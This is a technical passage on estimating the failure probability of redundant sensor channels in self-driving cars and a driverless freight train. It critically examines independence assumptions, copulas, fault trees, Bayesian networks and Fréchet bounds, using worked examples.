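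The framework starts from hazardous scenarios. In the main example, a stopped vehicle sticks out into the lane and the car ahead steers around it. This happens once in 50 hours, and if the system doesn't react, the collision is fatal in one case in ten. With a budget of 10⁻⁹ deaths per hour for this scenario, the system may fail to react in at most

10⁻⁹ / (0.02 × 0.1) = 5 × 10⁻⁷

of the encounters. Testing the complete system against this figure would take about two million successful runs, so the design relies on redundancy.

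A camera, a lidar and a radar channel each track objects with their own neural network and check the distance to the obstacle. The car makes an emergency stop if at least two of the three request it. This *two-out-of-three vote* protects against false alarms as well as misses, because one faulty channel can neither trigger braking nor prevent it. The vote fails to brake if at least two channels miss:

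P(vote fails) = p₁p₂ + p₁p₃ + p₂p₃ − 2p₁p₂p₃

The Bayesian estimates of the three channels' miss probabilities, given earlier, are roughly 0.001, 0.002 and 0.003 after 1,000 test encounters. If the misses are independent, the vote fails with a probability of 1.1 × 10⁻⁵. Reaching the same estimate by testing the whole system would take about 100,000 encounters, all ending in successful stops.

That saving depends on independence, which Werling and colleagues assume "in this first analysis" because the sensors work on different principles. Suppose instead that all the misses occur in the same 1% of encounters. Within these, the miss probabilities are a hundred times as high, about 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and the vote fails with a probability of 0.098. Over all encounters this is

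0.01 × 0.098 ≈ 9.8 × 10⁻⁴

or about 90 times the result for independent misses. The best of the three sensors has a miss probability of 1.0 × 10⁻³ by itself, so the other two would contribute almost nothing.

#### The role left for fault trees

Werling and colleagues use fault trees only where yes-or-no events are good enough. Early in a project, the team combines a fault tree with an event tree, which traces the possible consequences of a failure, to get a first estimate of the risk and the amount of data needed. Later, the team analyses random hardware failures with a fault tree or a similar method, using failure rates from databases and experience.

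They consider yes-or-no variables the main limitation of fault trees for perception. A channel that detects the obstacle five metres too late would count as a complete failure in a fault tree, although the car may still stop or at least hit the obstacle more slowly. The framework therefore models the distance at which each channel detects the obstacle. The vote takes effect when a second channel requests braking, at the median of the three trigger distances. Fault trees may also have difficulty with common causes discovered during development.

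The scenario can be a common cause. For example, both radar and lidar sometimes fail to separate a stationary object from its background. The team therefore estimates each channel's performance separately for each scenario.

#### Finding the factors that matter

The next step is *factor screening*, a series of experiments to find which conditions affect detection. Experts list possible factors, and the team varies them on a test track. The example has four factors: the stopped vehicle's offset, its rotation, the approaching car's speed, and rain.

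Varying one factor at a time took 100 runs and indicated that only offset and speed matter. Testing all 16 combinations six times each took 96 runs and revealed that the vehicle's orientation matters too. Werling and colleagues generated these results from a known formula, so the correct answer is certain. With factors coded as −1 for low and +1 for high, the effect of orientation is

−2 × orientation − 2 × orientation × speed

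At low speed the two terms cancel. The first design varied orientation only at low speed, so it could not find the effect.

A factor that weakly affects several channels should stay in the model because it can make them fail together. An engineer who tunes each channel separately would probably drop it.

#### Copulas

The factors also depend on each other, and the framework describes this with *copulas*. A copula separates how variables vary together from how each one varies alone. To find it, the analyst replaces each measured value by the fraction of the variable's distribution that lies at or below it. Every variable is then spread evenly between 0 and 1, and any pattern that remains between them is their dependence. For two variables X and Y with cumulative distributions F and G, the copula is the function K for which

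P(X ≤ x and Y ≤ y) = K(F(x), G(y))

If two variables are independent, their copula K(u, v) is u × v. A *Gaussian copula* uses the dependence pattern of the multivariate normal distribution and needs only one correlation for each pair of variables.

Werling and colleagues fit one to fleet data on four properties of the blocked-lane scenario. The strongest correlation is 0.24, between how far the stopped vehicle is offset and how far it intrudes into the lane. Even a correlation this small matters for rare events. Suppose each network in the running example misses when a hidden score falls into its worst 0.1%, and a Gaussian copula links the two scores. With a correlation of 0.24, the probability that both networks miss is about 10⁻⁵, ten times what it would be if the scores were independent. With a correlation of 0.5, it is about 5 × 10⁻⁵.

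Correlations are estimated mostly from ordinary encounters, but accidents depend on extreme ones. The type of copula determines how the dependence extends to those extremes. Under a Gaussian copula with a correlation below 1, very rare extremes become almost independent, which may be wrong for a camera and a lidar in dense fog.

#### Simulating the risk

For each channel, a regression formula predicts the detection distance from the scenario's properties. A simulation then generates 100,000 encounters. For each one, it samples the properties, then the three detection distances given those properties, and calculates the speed of any collision and the probability of an injury.

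In the example, the probability of a severe or fatal injury is 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ per encounter, or 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ per hour. The rate from this single scenario is about seven times the total assumed for human drivers, 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour. In the simulated encounters, most of the risk comes from high speed, and better brake control would hardly reduce it. The engineers in the example therefore limit how much faster the car may drive than traffic in the neighbouring lane. This remedy would have been harder to identify using a fault tree with yes-or-no events.

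The simulation still contains an assumption of conditional independence. In the published example, the regression explains about 48% of the variation in the logarithm of the detection distance, and the rest enters as independent noise. If some of that noise has a cause shared by several channels, such as dark paint on the stopped vehicle, late detections will coincide more often than in the simulation. The analyst can fit a copula to the residuals, as Werling and colleagues suggest for a camera's position and speed errors.

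Werling and colleagues treat complete failures to detect the obstacle differently. If they can identify a common cause, they split the data by that cause. Otherwise, they support independence with design measures, such as different sensor types and separate training data. These measures may not be enough because, as Eckhardt and Lee's formula shows, separately developed channels can still be more likely to fail in the same encounters. Werling and colleagues mention the beta factor as an alternative but point out that rare failures provide little data for estimating it.

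#### The objection to ISO 26262 decomposition

ISO 26262 assigns safety requirements an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) from A to D, with D the strictest. Under a rule called *decomposition*, developers can meet an ASIL D requirement with two redundant elements built to ASIL B. The elements must be sufficiently independent, and each must meet the original requirement by itself.

A perception channel cannot satisfy the second condition. For example, a channel that misses 1 in 1,000 stopped vehicles cannot by itself meet a requirement to avoid hitting them. Each of BMW's three channels therefore keeps the integrity level of the whole function, even though the vote prevents an error in any single channel from affecting the brakes. Werling and colleagues regard this as a limitation of the standard. They propose calculating how software faults and performance limits interact, but concede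 that the necessary assumptions would first have to be agreed, for example in a revised standard.

The objection is reasonable, but the proposed calculation would again depend on joint failures. Suppose the lidar channel in the running example has a software fault that hides the obstacle in 1 encounter in 10,000. If the fault is unrelated to the camera network's misses, it adds 10⁻⁷ to the probability of the top event. If it occurs only in spray, where the camera network misses 20% of obstacles, it adds 2 × 10⁻⁵. Less rigorous development would be easy to defend in the first case but not in the second.

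### Methods that keep both the tree and the network

Some researchers build a fault tree first and then convert it. Dai and Kantarci do this for collisions of an autonomous vehicle, with 29 basic events ranging from camera failure to cyberattack. They allow a total of 100 failures per 10⁹ hours and report that perception is the largest contributor, with 46.06. (One passage has 40.06, but only 46.06 makes the four contributions add up to 100.)

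This result is weak evidence about real vehicles, because the researchers assigned the failure rates at random within the total. Eighteen of the events can cause a collision on their own, and eight of these belong to perception. If all eighteen had the same rate, perception would account for 44% of the total. The ranking therefore mostly reflects how finely the analysts divided each subsystem. The Bayesian network gives the same collision probability as the fault tree, 0.001 in 10,000 hours, which confirms that the conversion is correct. The paper doesn't describe adding any arrows between causes, so the conversion adds no dependence to the model.

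In the master's thesis *Bayesian Validation Based Fault Tree Analysis for Enhancing Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, Dai (2025) analyses failures of PointPillars, a neural network for detecting objects, on KITTI recordings. In the Bayesian network, weather and occlusion each have four states and an arrow to the event "failure to detect objects". Dai names them as the main contributors to detection failures, with 45.76% for weather and 58.72% for occlusion.

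These figures are the probabilities of adverse weather and of occlusion, given that detection has failed. They add up to more than 100%, so they do not divide the failures between the two conditions. The prior probabilities are 37.78% and 49.50%, so failures are only about 1.4 times as likely in adverse weather as otherwise, and 1.5 times as likely with occlusion as without it.

Converting a fault tree into a Bayesian network also carries over the tree's mistakes. The tree behind the thesis treats adverse weather or occlusion as sufficient for a failure, even though detectors find most objects in rain. If the network keeps this rule, the figures for occlusion imply that detection fails in 84% of all cases (0.4950/0.5872).

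Gansch and colleagues group *Toward a Hybrid Causal Framework for Autonomous Vehicle Safety Analysis* (Thomas and Groth, 2023) with BMW's framework, among methods that draw a causal graph but use it only to calculate correlations. By that classification, neither method calculates interventions of the kind needed in the brightness example. Zeller's deficiency trees, which keep the form of a fault tree, could supply the starting graph for a combined method.

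### Data, experts and missing causes

The greater freedom of a Bayesian network requires many more probabilities. A variable with five parents, each with four states, needs a probability table with 4⁵ = 1,024 rows, and each row needs its own data. Dai names the growing tables and computing effort as a limitation. Regression needs fewer numbers, but the analyst has to assume the shape of the relationship. The BMW formula for detection distance, for example, needs only four coefficients and the size of the noise.

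Adee's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies*, shows how quickly real data become sparse when divided among many conditions. It uses about 20,000 labelled objects from lidar recordings, mostly made on European motorways. Misses depend on occlusion, reflection and truncation (an object lying partly outside the sensor's view), which gives 16 combinations. Because performance varies around the vehicle, Adee also divides the surroundings into cells of 20 by 10 metres and fits separate tables for each.

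Within the range considered, there are about 140 cells and thus 2,240 miss probabilities. The data average nine objects per probability, far too few to establish a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, and many cells have no data for some conditions. Even so, the lidar network clearly misses more objects when they are largely occluded. Rain had only a slight effect, possibly because the recordings contained only light rain.

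Experts can fill the gaps, but they may disagree. Dai took some of the initial probabilities from expert judgement and acknowledges that this introduces subjectivity and bias. Estimates are hardest to check for the rare combinations that matter most at an AND gate. In the running example, spray occurs in 0.2% of encounters, so a random sample of 3,000 encounters would contain about six with spray. BMW's framework deals with this by re-enacting rare scenarios on a test track.

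Neither data nor experts can fill in a probability table for a cause that is missing from the graph. An analyst can add a root variable for unnamed shared causes, with a probability based on a beta factor, but this brings back all the uncertainty of that factor. Adee instead searches for missing causes in the recordings. The method fits the Bayesian network to 80% of the data and then checks, for each scene in the remaining 20%, whether more than 5% of the outcomes fall among the 5% that are least likely under the network. Experts then decide whether each flagged scene is due to chance or to a new triggering condition.

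In the thesis, this search led to adding traffic density to the graph. Such a low threshold will flag many scenes by chance alone, so the experts have a lot to sort through. The method also needs recordings in which the unknown cause occurred, and a condition present in 1 encounter in 10,000 would account for only about two of Adee's 20,000 objects.

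## How much evidence a claim of independence needs

Fault trees and Bayesian networks contain only the shared causes that analysts have found, and analysts usually treat the remaining failures as independent. They have good reason to, because the alternative is to test the complete vehicle long enough to measure its failure rate directly. Werling and colleagues call this the "approval trap", since it would take a large fleet and many years.

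### The case for multiplying

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, calculated how much data it would take to show directly that a car's perception is safer than human drivers. German traffic in 2019 caused about one death per 250 million kilometres. They required automated cars to be at least ten times safer, which would take 1.5 trillion labelled images in the most favourable case. Labelling them would cost about 1.2 trillion euros, a third of Germany's annual economic output. If two redundant networks fail independently, the failure probability allowed for each is the square root of the overall target, and 52 million images are enough. With three independent networks, 1.5 million are enough.

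A more careful version of the argument appears in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), by Shai Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues at Mobileye, a supplier of driver-assistance and automated driving systems. The target is at most one safety-critical sensing mistake in 10⁹ hours. Checking this directly would mean recording 3.3 million cars for a year. Mobileye proposed building three subsystems, each engineered separately and with a different technology, and letting the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous.

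The argument does not need full independence. It needs only a constant c such that, for any two subsystems,

P(both err) ≤ c × P(first errs) × P(second errs)

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call this *one-sided c-approximate independence*. Full independence satisfies it with c = 1. The majority overlooks a danger only if at least two of the three subsystems do. There are three possible pairs, so if each subsystem errs with probability at most p, the majority overlooks a danger with probability at most 3cp². The same bound applies to "ghosts", nonexistent dangers that make the car brake hard, so the probability of either error is at most 6cp². Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues conclude that about 10⁵ examples per subsystem can replace 10⁹ for the whole system.

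Every pair of subsystems satisfies the condition for some c, so it says nothing until c has a value, and the paper doesn't give one. The formula shows what different values would mean for the target of 10⁻⁹ per hour:

| c | Errors per hour allowed in each subsystem | Hours per allowed error | Share of a subsystem's errors that another may repeat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 77,000 | 1 in 77,000 |
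| 10 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 245,000 | 1 in 24,000 |
| 100 | 1.3 × 10⁻⁶ | 775,000 | 1 in 7,700 |
| 1,000 | 4.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.4 million | 1 in 2,400 |

The argument depends on the two subsystems sharing very few errors. Even a c of 1,000 cuts the testing by a factor of 400, but it means that the second subsystem repeats no more than 1 in 2,400 of the first one's errors. The usual beta factors, 1% to 10%, are far higher. If the subsystems share 5% of their errors, each would need about 300 million hours of testing, and the reduction shrinks to a factor of three.

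Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the physics of the sensors to support a moderate c. Radar works well in bad weather but can be misled by irrelevant metal objects, while a camera works poorly in bad weather but is not misled by such objects. Fog and heavy rain affect both camera and lidar, but Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues expect the camera to miss objects and the lidar to report ghosts, because particles in the air reflect its light. The argument is sensible for radar but weaker for lidar, because fog and rain also attenuate the laser signal, as Possenti and colleagues note, and a weak enough signal makes the lidar miss objects too.

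Mobileye's later designs have two perception subsystems, one with cameras only and one with radar and lidar. *True Redundancy* explains that each subsystem builds a full model of the scene, whereas sensors in other vehicles often contribute parts of a single model. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) makes the same point against merging all sensors into one channel. Separating the subsystems removes a real source of dependence. But Mobileye's page about safety methodology goes further and gives the probability of missing a critical object as the product of the two subsystems' probabilities, omitting the constant c.

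Mobileye has more recently put less weight on multiplying failure probabilities. In *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024) argue that a long mean time between failures is critical but not sufficient to demonstrate safety, and they add a requirement to eliminate unreasonable risk. For rare, unpredictable errors, Driving Vision News' *Mobileye CEO Presentation "Now. Next. Beyond"* reports an arrangement of subsystems in which any failure must involve at least two of them. In fault-tree terms, every minimal cut set has at least two members. Engineers can check this on a drawing, but they need other evidence to estimate how often two subsystems fail together.

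### The freight train from fault tree to hazard rate

Gleirscher and colleagues worked through the whole argument for their driverless freight train, which runs at up to 120 km/h. Their fault tree covers one module with two channels, and its top event is that the module reports "no obstacle" when there is one. This can happen in two main ways. Either the channels contradict each other while a transient fault stops the voter from reacting, or both channels fail at once, because of simultaneous sensor failures or because both programs miss the obstacle. The tree has no events for programming errors because the developers are to follow SIL 4, the strictest integrity level.

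The neural-network channel and the conventional channel of each module have separate cameras, processor boards, power supplies and wiring, and they exchange no data. To find out whether a channel has blind spots, Gleirscher and colleagues propose sorting obstacle images into classes, each containing images that the software treats alike, and drawing random images until every class has appeared. The number of draws follows from the coupon collector's problem of how many packets one must buy to complete a set of cards. If many further draws show no obstacle outside the known classes, the testers can conclude with a stated confidence that they have found all classes.

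The hazard rate comes from the multiplication described earlier. A miss rate of 4% per channel gives 0.0016 per module. Three modules together give 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁰ dangerous misses per hour, about 1/290 of the target of 10⁻⁷. Gleirscher and colleagues obtained the figure for one module from a Markov model that also includes sensor, communication-link and voter faults, but these had no significant effect. The three modules differ in their training and in their image-processing software.

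Gleirscher and colleagues concede that under the railway standard EN 50129, redundancy counts only as protection against random hardware faults. They propose certifying under ANSI/UL 4600, a standard for autonomous products, which allows the failure model to include errors that remain after training.

#### Weather and explanations

The first of two arguments for the independence of the channels concerns weather. Fog, snow and sandstorms affect both cameras, and Gleirscher and colleagues accept that this common cause is unavoidable. But they expect the sensors to detect it, because dense fog produces a series of identical images without shapes, and a snowstorm produces something like white noise. At least one channel should then raise an alarm, and the train makes an emergency stop. The channels therefore need to be independent only when no such condition is present.

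This works for weather bad enough to blank out the picture. Thin fog leaves shapes visible and still hides some obstacles. Suppose it is present in 1% of encounters without setting off the alarm, and that each of the six channels then misses 30% of obstacles, independently of the others. All six miss with a probability of

0.01 × 0.3⁶ ≈ 7.3 × 10⁻⁶

which gives 6 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous misses per hour, six times the target. The fog would account for only 0.3 percentage points of each channel's 4% miss rate, so nobody would notice it in the channel's test results.

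The second argument is a statistical test. Testers run both channels on the same images, and an algorithm identifies the pixels that were essential for each channel's answer. The testers then apply a *chi-squared test*, which measures how far the observed combinations of two variables depart from what independence predicts. If the two sets of pixels are dependent, the developers retrain the network on other data or change its structure. If not, Gleirscher and colleagues conclude that the misses are independent too. They propose this test but report no results from it.

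Independence between the two channels' essential pixels does not show that the channels fail independently. Suppose the network recognises a fallen tree by its texture and the conventional program by the gap it makes in the rails. Their essential pixels may be unrelated across thousands of images, yet both channels can miss a dark tree at the mouth of a tunnel, where neither the texture nor the gap is visible. If two variables are independent, quantities calculated separately from each are also independent, but this rule does not apply here because whether a channel has missed an obstacle cannot be calculated from its essential pixels.

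The test could also reject two channels whose rare misses are unrelated. When both channels correctly detect the same obstacle, the essential pixels of each should lie on that obstacle, so the two sets of pixels will tend to overlap.

### What the target leaves room for

As calculated earlier, the target allows the train to overlook 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ of all obstacles. The independent misses use up almost none of this. But each module misses 0.0016 of all obstacles, so the train fails its target if all three share more than

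1.2 × 10⁻⁶ / 0.0016 = 0.00075

of these misses, or 0.075%. Put differently, it is enough that 1.2 obstacles in a million are of a kind that defeats every channel. As the difficulty model showed, separately developed channels tend to fail on the same hard inputs, so a few such obstacles would be no surprise. A grey tarpaulin lying flat between the rails at dusk might be one.

Tests on pairs of modules would not show that all three are independent either, even with a perfect result. Suppose any two modules miss together in exactly 0.0016² = 2.56 × 10⁻⁶ of encounters, as independence predicts. The third module could still miss whenever any two do. The probability of a triple miss would then also be 2.56 × 10⁻⁶, and the hazard rate would be 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, about twice the target.

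To rule out a joint miss probability above 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ with 95% confidence, testers need about 2.5 million obstacle encounters without a triple miss, by the 3/p rule. A single train would need 3,400 years to meet that many obstacles, and a fleet of 1,000 trains would need more than three years. Testers can save some work by checking the other two modules only on the obstacles that a given module misses, about 4,000 of the 2.5 million. But they still have to encounter or stage all 2.5 million, which amounts to the whole-system test that multiplying the modules' miss probabilities was supposed to replace.

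### Why finding no dependence proves little

Testers might try to manage with less evidence by looking for signs of dependence in a moderate number of encounters and assuming independence if they find none. In the running example, such a test would have to detect a difference in how often the two networks miss together. If they are independent, this happens in 1 encounter in a million. With a beta factor of 5%, it happens about fifty times as often, in 5.1 × 10⁻⁵ of encounters.

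| Encounters in the test | Joint misses expected if independent | Joint misses expected with β = 5% | Chance of no joint miss with β = 5% | Upper bound after no joint miss (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 0.003 | 0.15 | 86% | 10⁻³ |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.5 | 60% | 3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 30,000 | 0.03 | 1.5 | 22% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 5.1 | 0.6% | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |

A test of 10,000 encounters would produce about ten misses per network, enough to estimate each miss rate roughly. It would probably contain no joint misses, even though the networks are strongly dependent. A test with no joint misses supports only the conclusion that the joint miss probability is at most 3 × 10⁻⁴, which is 300 times the product of the two miss rates.

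The chi-squared test has very little *power* here, meaning little chance of detecting a real effect, because both networks handle nearly all the encounters correctly. By a common rule of thumb, the test also needs at least five expected cases in every combination, including "both miss", which takes five million encounters in the running example.

Gottschalk and colleagues showed that two networks that each fail with probability p keep the benefit of independence only if the correlation ρ between their errors is not much larger than p. This correlation acts as a beta factor, as Cohen's kappa did earlier. Even if the true correlation is zero, showing that it lies below p takes a few times 1/p² examples. For the running example that is about three million, the same number needed to test directly whether both networks miss together in at most 1 encounter in a million. Even a correlation of 0.01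 would limit the saving in test data to a factor of about 100, and Gottschalk and colleagues remark that correlations this low are rare in nature.

For the train, correlations between pairs of channels are an even worse guide. A cause that defeats all six channels in 1.2 encounters per million raises the joint miss probability of any two channels by less than 0.1% of its value. A chi-squared test at the 5% level would need roughly ten billion obstacle images to have an 80% chance of detecting this increase. Counting the encounters in which every channel fails takes far less data.

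The test is useful when it detects dependence. Gottschalk and colleagues applied it to pairs of small networks that classify handwritten letters or everyday photographs. The correlations were between 0.57 and 0.74, and the test rejected independence in every case, including pairs with different training data, designs and starting values. Separate training data reduced the correlation most, and the other two changes barely affected it.

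They also checked for conditional independence by sorting the images into eight groups according to how uncertain the two networks were, as a proxy for difficulty. The correlation fell to about 0.25 in the most uncertain group, but the test still rejected independence. In another experiment, the networks viewed three-dimensional digits from different directions, as a simplified version of using different sensors. This reduced the correlation more, but not enough to save as much test data as hoped.

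These networks misclassified about 10% of the letters and 30% of the photographs, so the researchers had thousands of errors to compare. A network good enough for a vehicle makes very few errors. *Bayesian Test Design for Reliability Assessments of Safety-Relevant Environment Sensors* shows that engineers can allow for dependent errors when they plan test drives, but doing so does not make joint misses easier to observe.

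### Joint misses on real recordings

Published counts of joint misses by real camera and lidar networks are hard to find. Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026) provide one in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, though their aim was to improve fusion, not to test independence. They ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on the nuScenes validation set and recorded which detectors, if any, found each of 187,544 labelled objects. The figures in the last column assume independence and are the products of the two detectors' miss rates.

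| Distance from the car | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss | Both miss if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10 m | 18.7% | 15.6% | 5.2% | 2.9% |
| 10–30 m | 42.5% | 31.0% | 19.7% | 13.2% |
| 30–50 m | 62.1% | 42.9% | 35.2% | 26.6% |
| Over 50 m | 77.1% | 62.1% | 58.3% | 47.9% |
| All | 53.6% | 39.8% | 31.2% | 21.3% |

In all four distance bands, the camera and lidar miss the same object more often than independence predicts. A Bayesian network that included distance, an obvious shared cause, but assumed that misses were independent given distance would therefore underestimate the probability of a joint miss in every band. Within 10 metres, the camera misses 19% of all objects but a third of those the lidar misses. For cars at all distances, the two detectors miss together 1.9 times as often as independent detectors would.

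The modest excess could hardly be larger, because the camera misses 53.6% of all objects. At that rate, the joint miss rate cannot exceed 1.9 times the product of the separate rates, even if the camera misses everything that the lidar misses. Correlation allows a fairer comparison with networks that miss less often. Within 10 metres, the correlation between camera and lidar misses is about 0.16. If it were the same for two networks that each miss 1 obstacle in 1,000, both would miss in 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ of encounters, or 160 times the product of their separate rates.

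That number is unsuitable for a safety case. The labels include distant and heavily hidden objects for which no car would need to brake. Cao and colleagues also counted objects in single frames rather than encounters, and many of the frames show the same objects again. Their data don't record weather or lighting for individual objects. The counts do show that these two detectors were not independent, even at close range, although they use different physical principles.

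Cao and colleagues could count the joint misses because people had labelled the objects. Data from ordinary driving has no such labels, which *Redundant Sensor-Based Perception Sensor Reliability Estimation from Field Tests without Reference Truth* (2023) describes as a significant challenge for field tests. Without labels, the sensors can be compared with each other, but this reveals only the objects that at least one of them detected.

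Biologists who count animals have a formula for the unseen rest. They catch and mark some animals, catch a second sample, and infer the total from the overlap. For two sensors it reads

missed by both ≈ (camera only × lidar only) / found by both

In the nuScenes data, the camera alone found 8.6% of objects, the lidar alone found 22.4%, and both found 37.8%. The formula estimates that both sensors missed 5.1%, but the true figure is 31.2%. The estimate is too low because the formula assumes that the two sensors miss objects independently. This method therefore cannot establish independence from unlabelled field data.

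### Bounds without an assumption about dependence

An analyst who knows only the two miss probabilities can still say something about their combination. "Both miss" cannot be more likely than either miss alone. And since the probability that at least one misses cannot exceed 1, the two probabilities can add up to more than 1 only if they overlap. Therefore

max(0, P(A) + P(B) − 1) ≤ P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B))

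These are the *Fréchet bounds*. For the two networks of the running example, they are 0 and 10⁻³, and the product, 10⁻⁶, is one value between them. For the six channels of the freight train, the bounds are 0 and 0.04, so the hazard rate could be as high as 3.3 × 10⁻³ per hour, which is 33,000 times the target.

Such a wide range is a fair description of what separate tests of each channel establish. Additional knowledge narrows it. One way is to test each network separately under different conditions, apply the bounds within each condition, and add up the results. Suppose that 20% of encounters happen in darkness and that these account for 90% of the camera network's misses, while the lidar network misses only 1 obstacle in 10,000 in the dark. As shares of all encounters, the misses are:

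| Condition | Camera misses | Lidar misses | Both miss, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darkness | 0.0009 | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Daylight | 0.0001 | 0.00098 | 0.0001 |
| Total | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.00012 |

Choosing sensors with different weaknesses lowers the upper bound from 10⁻³ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ without any assumption of independence. The designers can support the reduced bound by testing one network at a time. Establishing the lidar network's miss rate in the dark would take about 30,000 encounters. The same method does not lower the bound where the weaknesses coincide, so splitting the encounters by dense spray, which affects both networks equally in the earlier example, leaves it at 10⁻³.

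Mobileye's condition also fits here, since a justified value of c gives an upper bound of c times the product. A joint test fits too. The next table combines the two miss probabilities of 0.001 with one further piece of knowledge at a time, then adds the shared computer fault probability of 10⁻⁶ to get the probability of the top event.

| Further knowledge | Both networks miss | Top event |
|---|---|---|
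| None | 0 to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³ |
| Separate miss rates for darkness and daylight | 0 to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁶ to 1.2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 100,000 encounters without a joint miss (95% confidence) | 0 to 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| A justified c of 10 | 0 to 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁶ to 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Full independence | 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁶ |

A cautious analyst can report the range, state what each end depends on, and present the product as the result if failures are independent. Products can also be used harmlessly to compare designs. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (Ferreira and Fallahi, 2026) combines the contributions of several sensors with the formula for independent failures, but states that the result is an engineering score, not a probability, and that common causes need separate treatment.

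An operator can decide by comparing the accumulating evidence with what the target requires. The freight train meets its target if fewer than 1.2 obstacles in a million are missed by all six channels. After 100,000 encounters without a triple miss, the data would support an upper bound on the hazard rate of 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ per hour, still 25 times the target. The operator could then fence the line, so that the train meets fewer obstacles, or keep a driver on board until there have been more such encounters.
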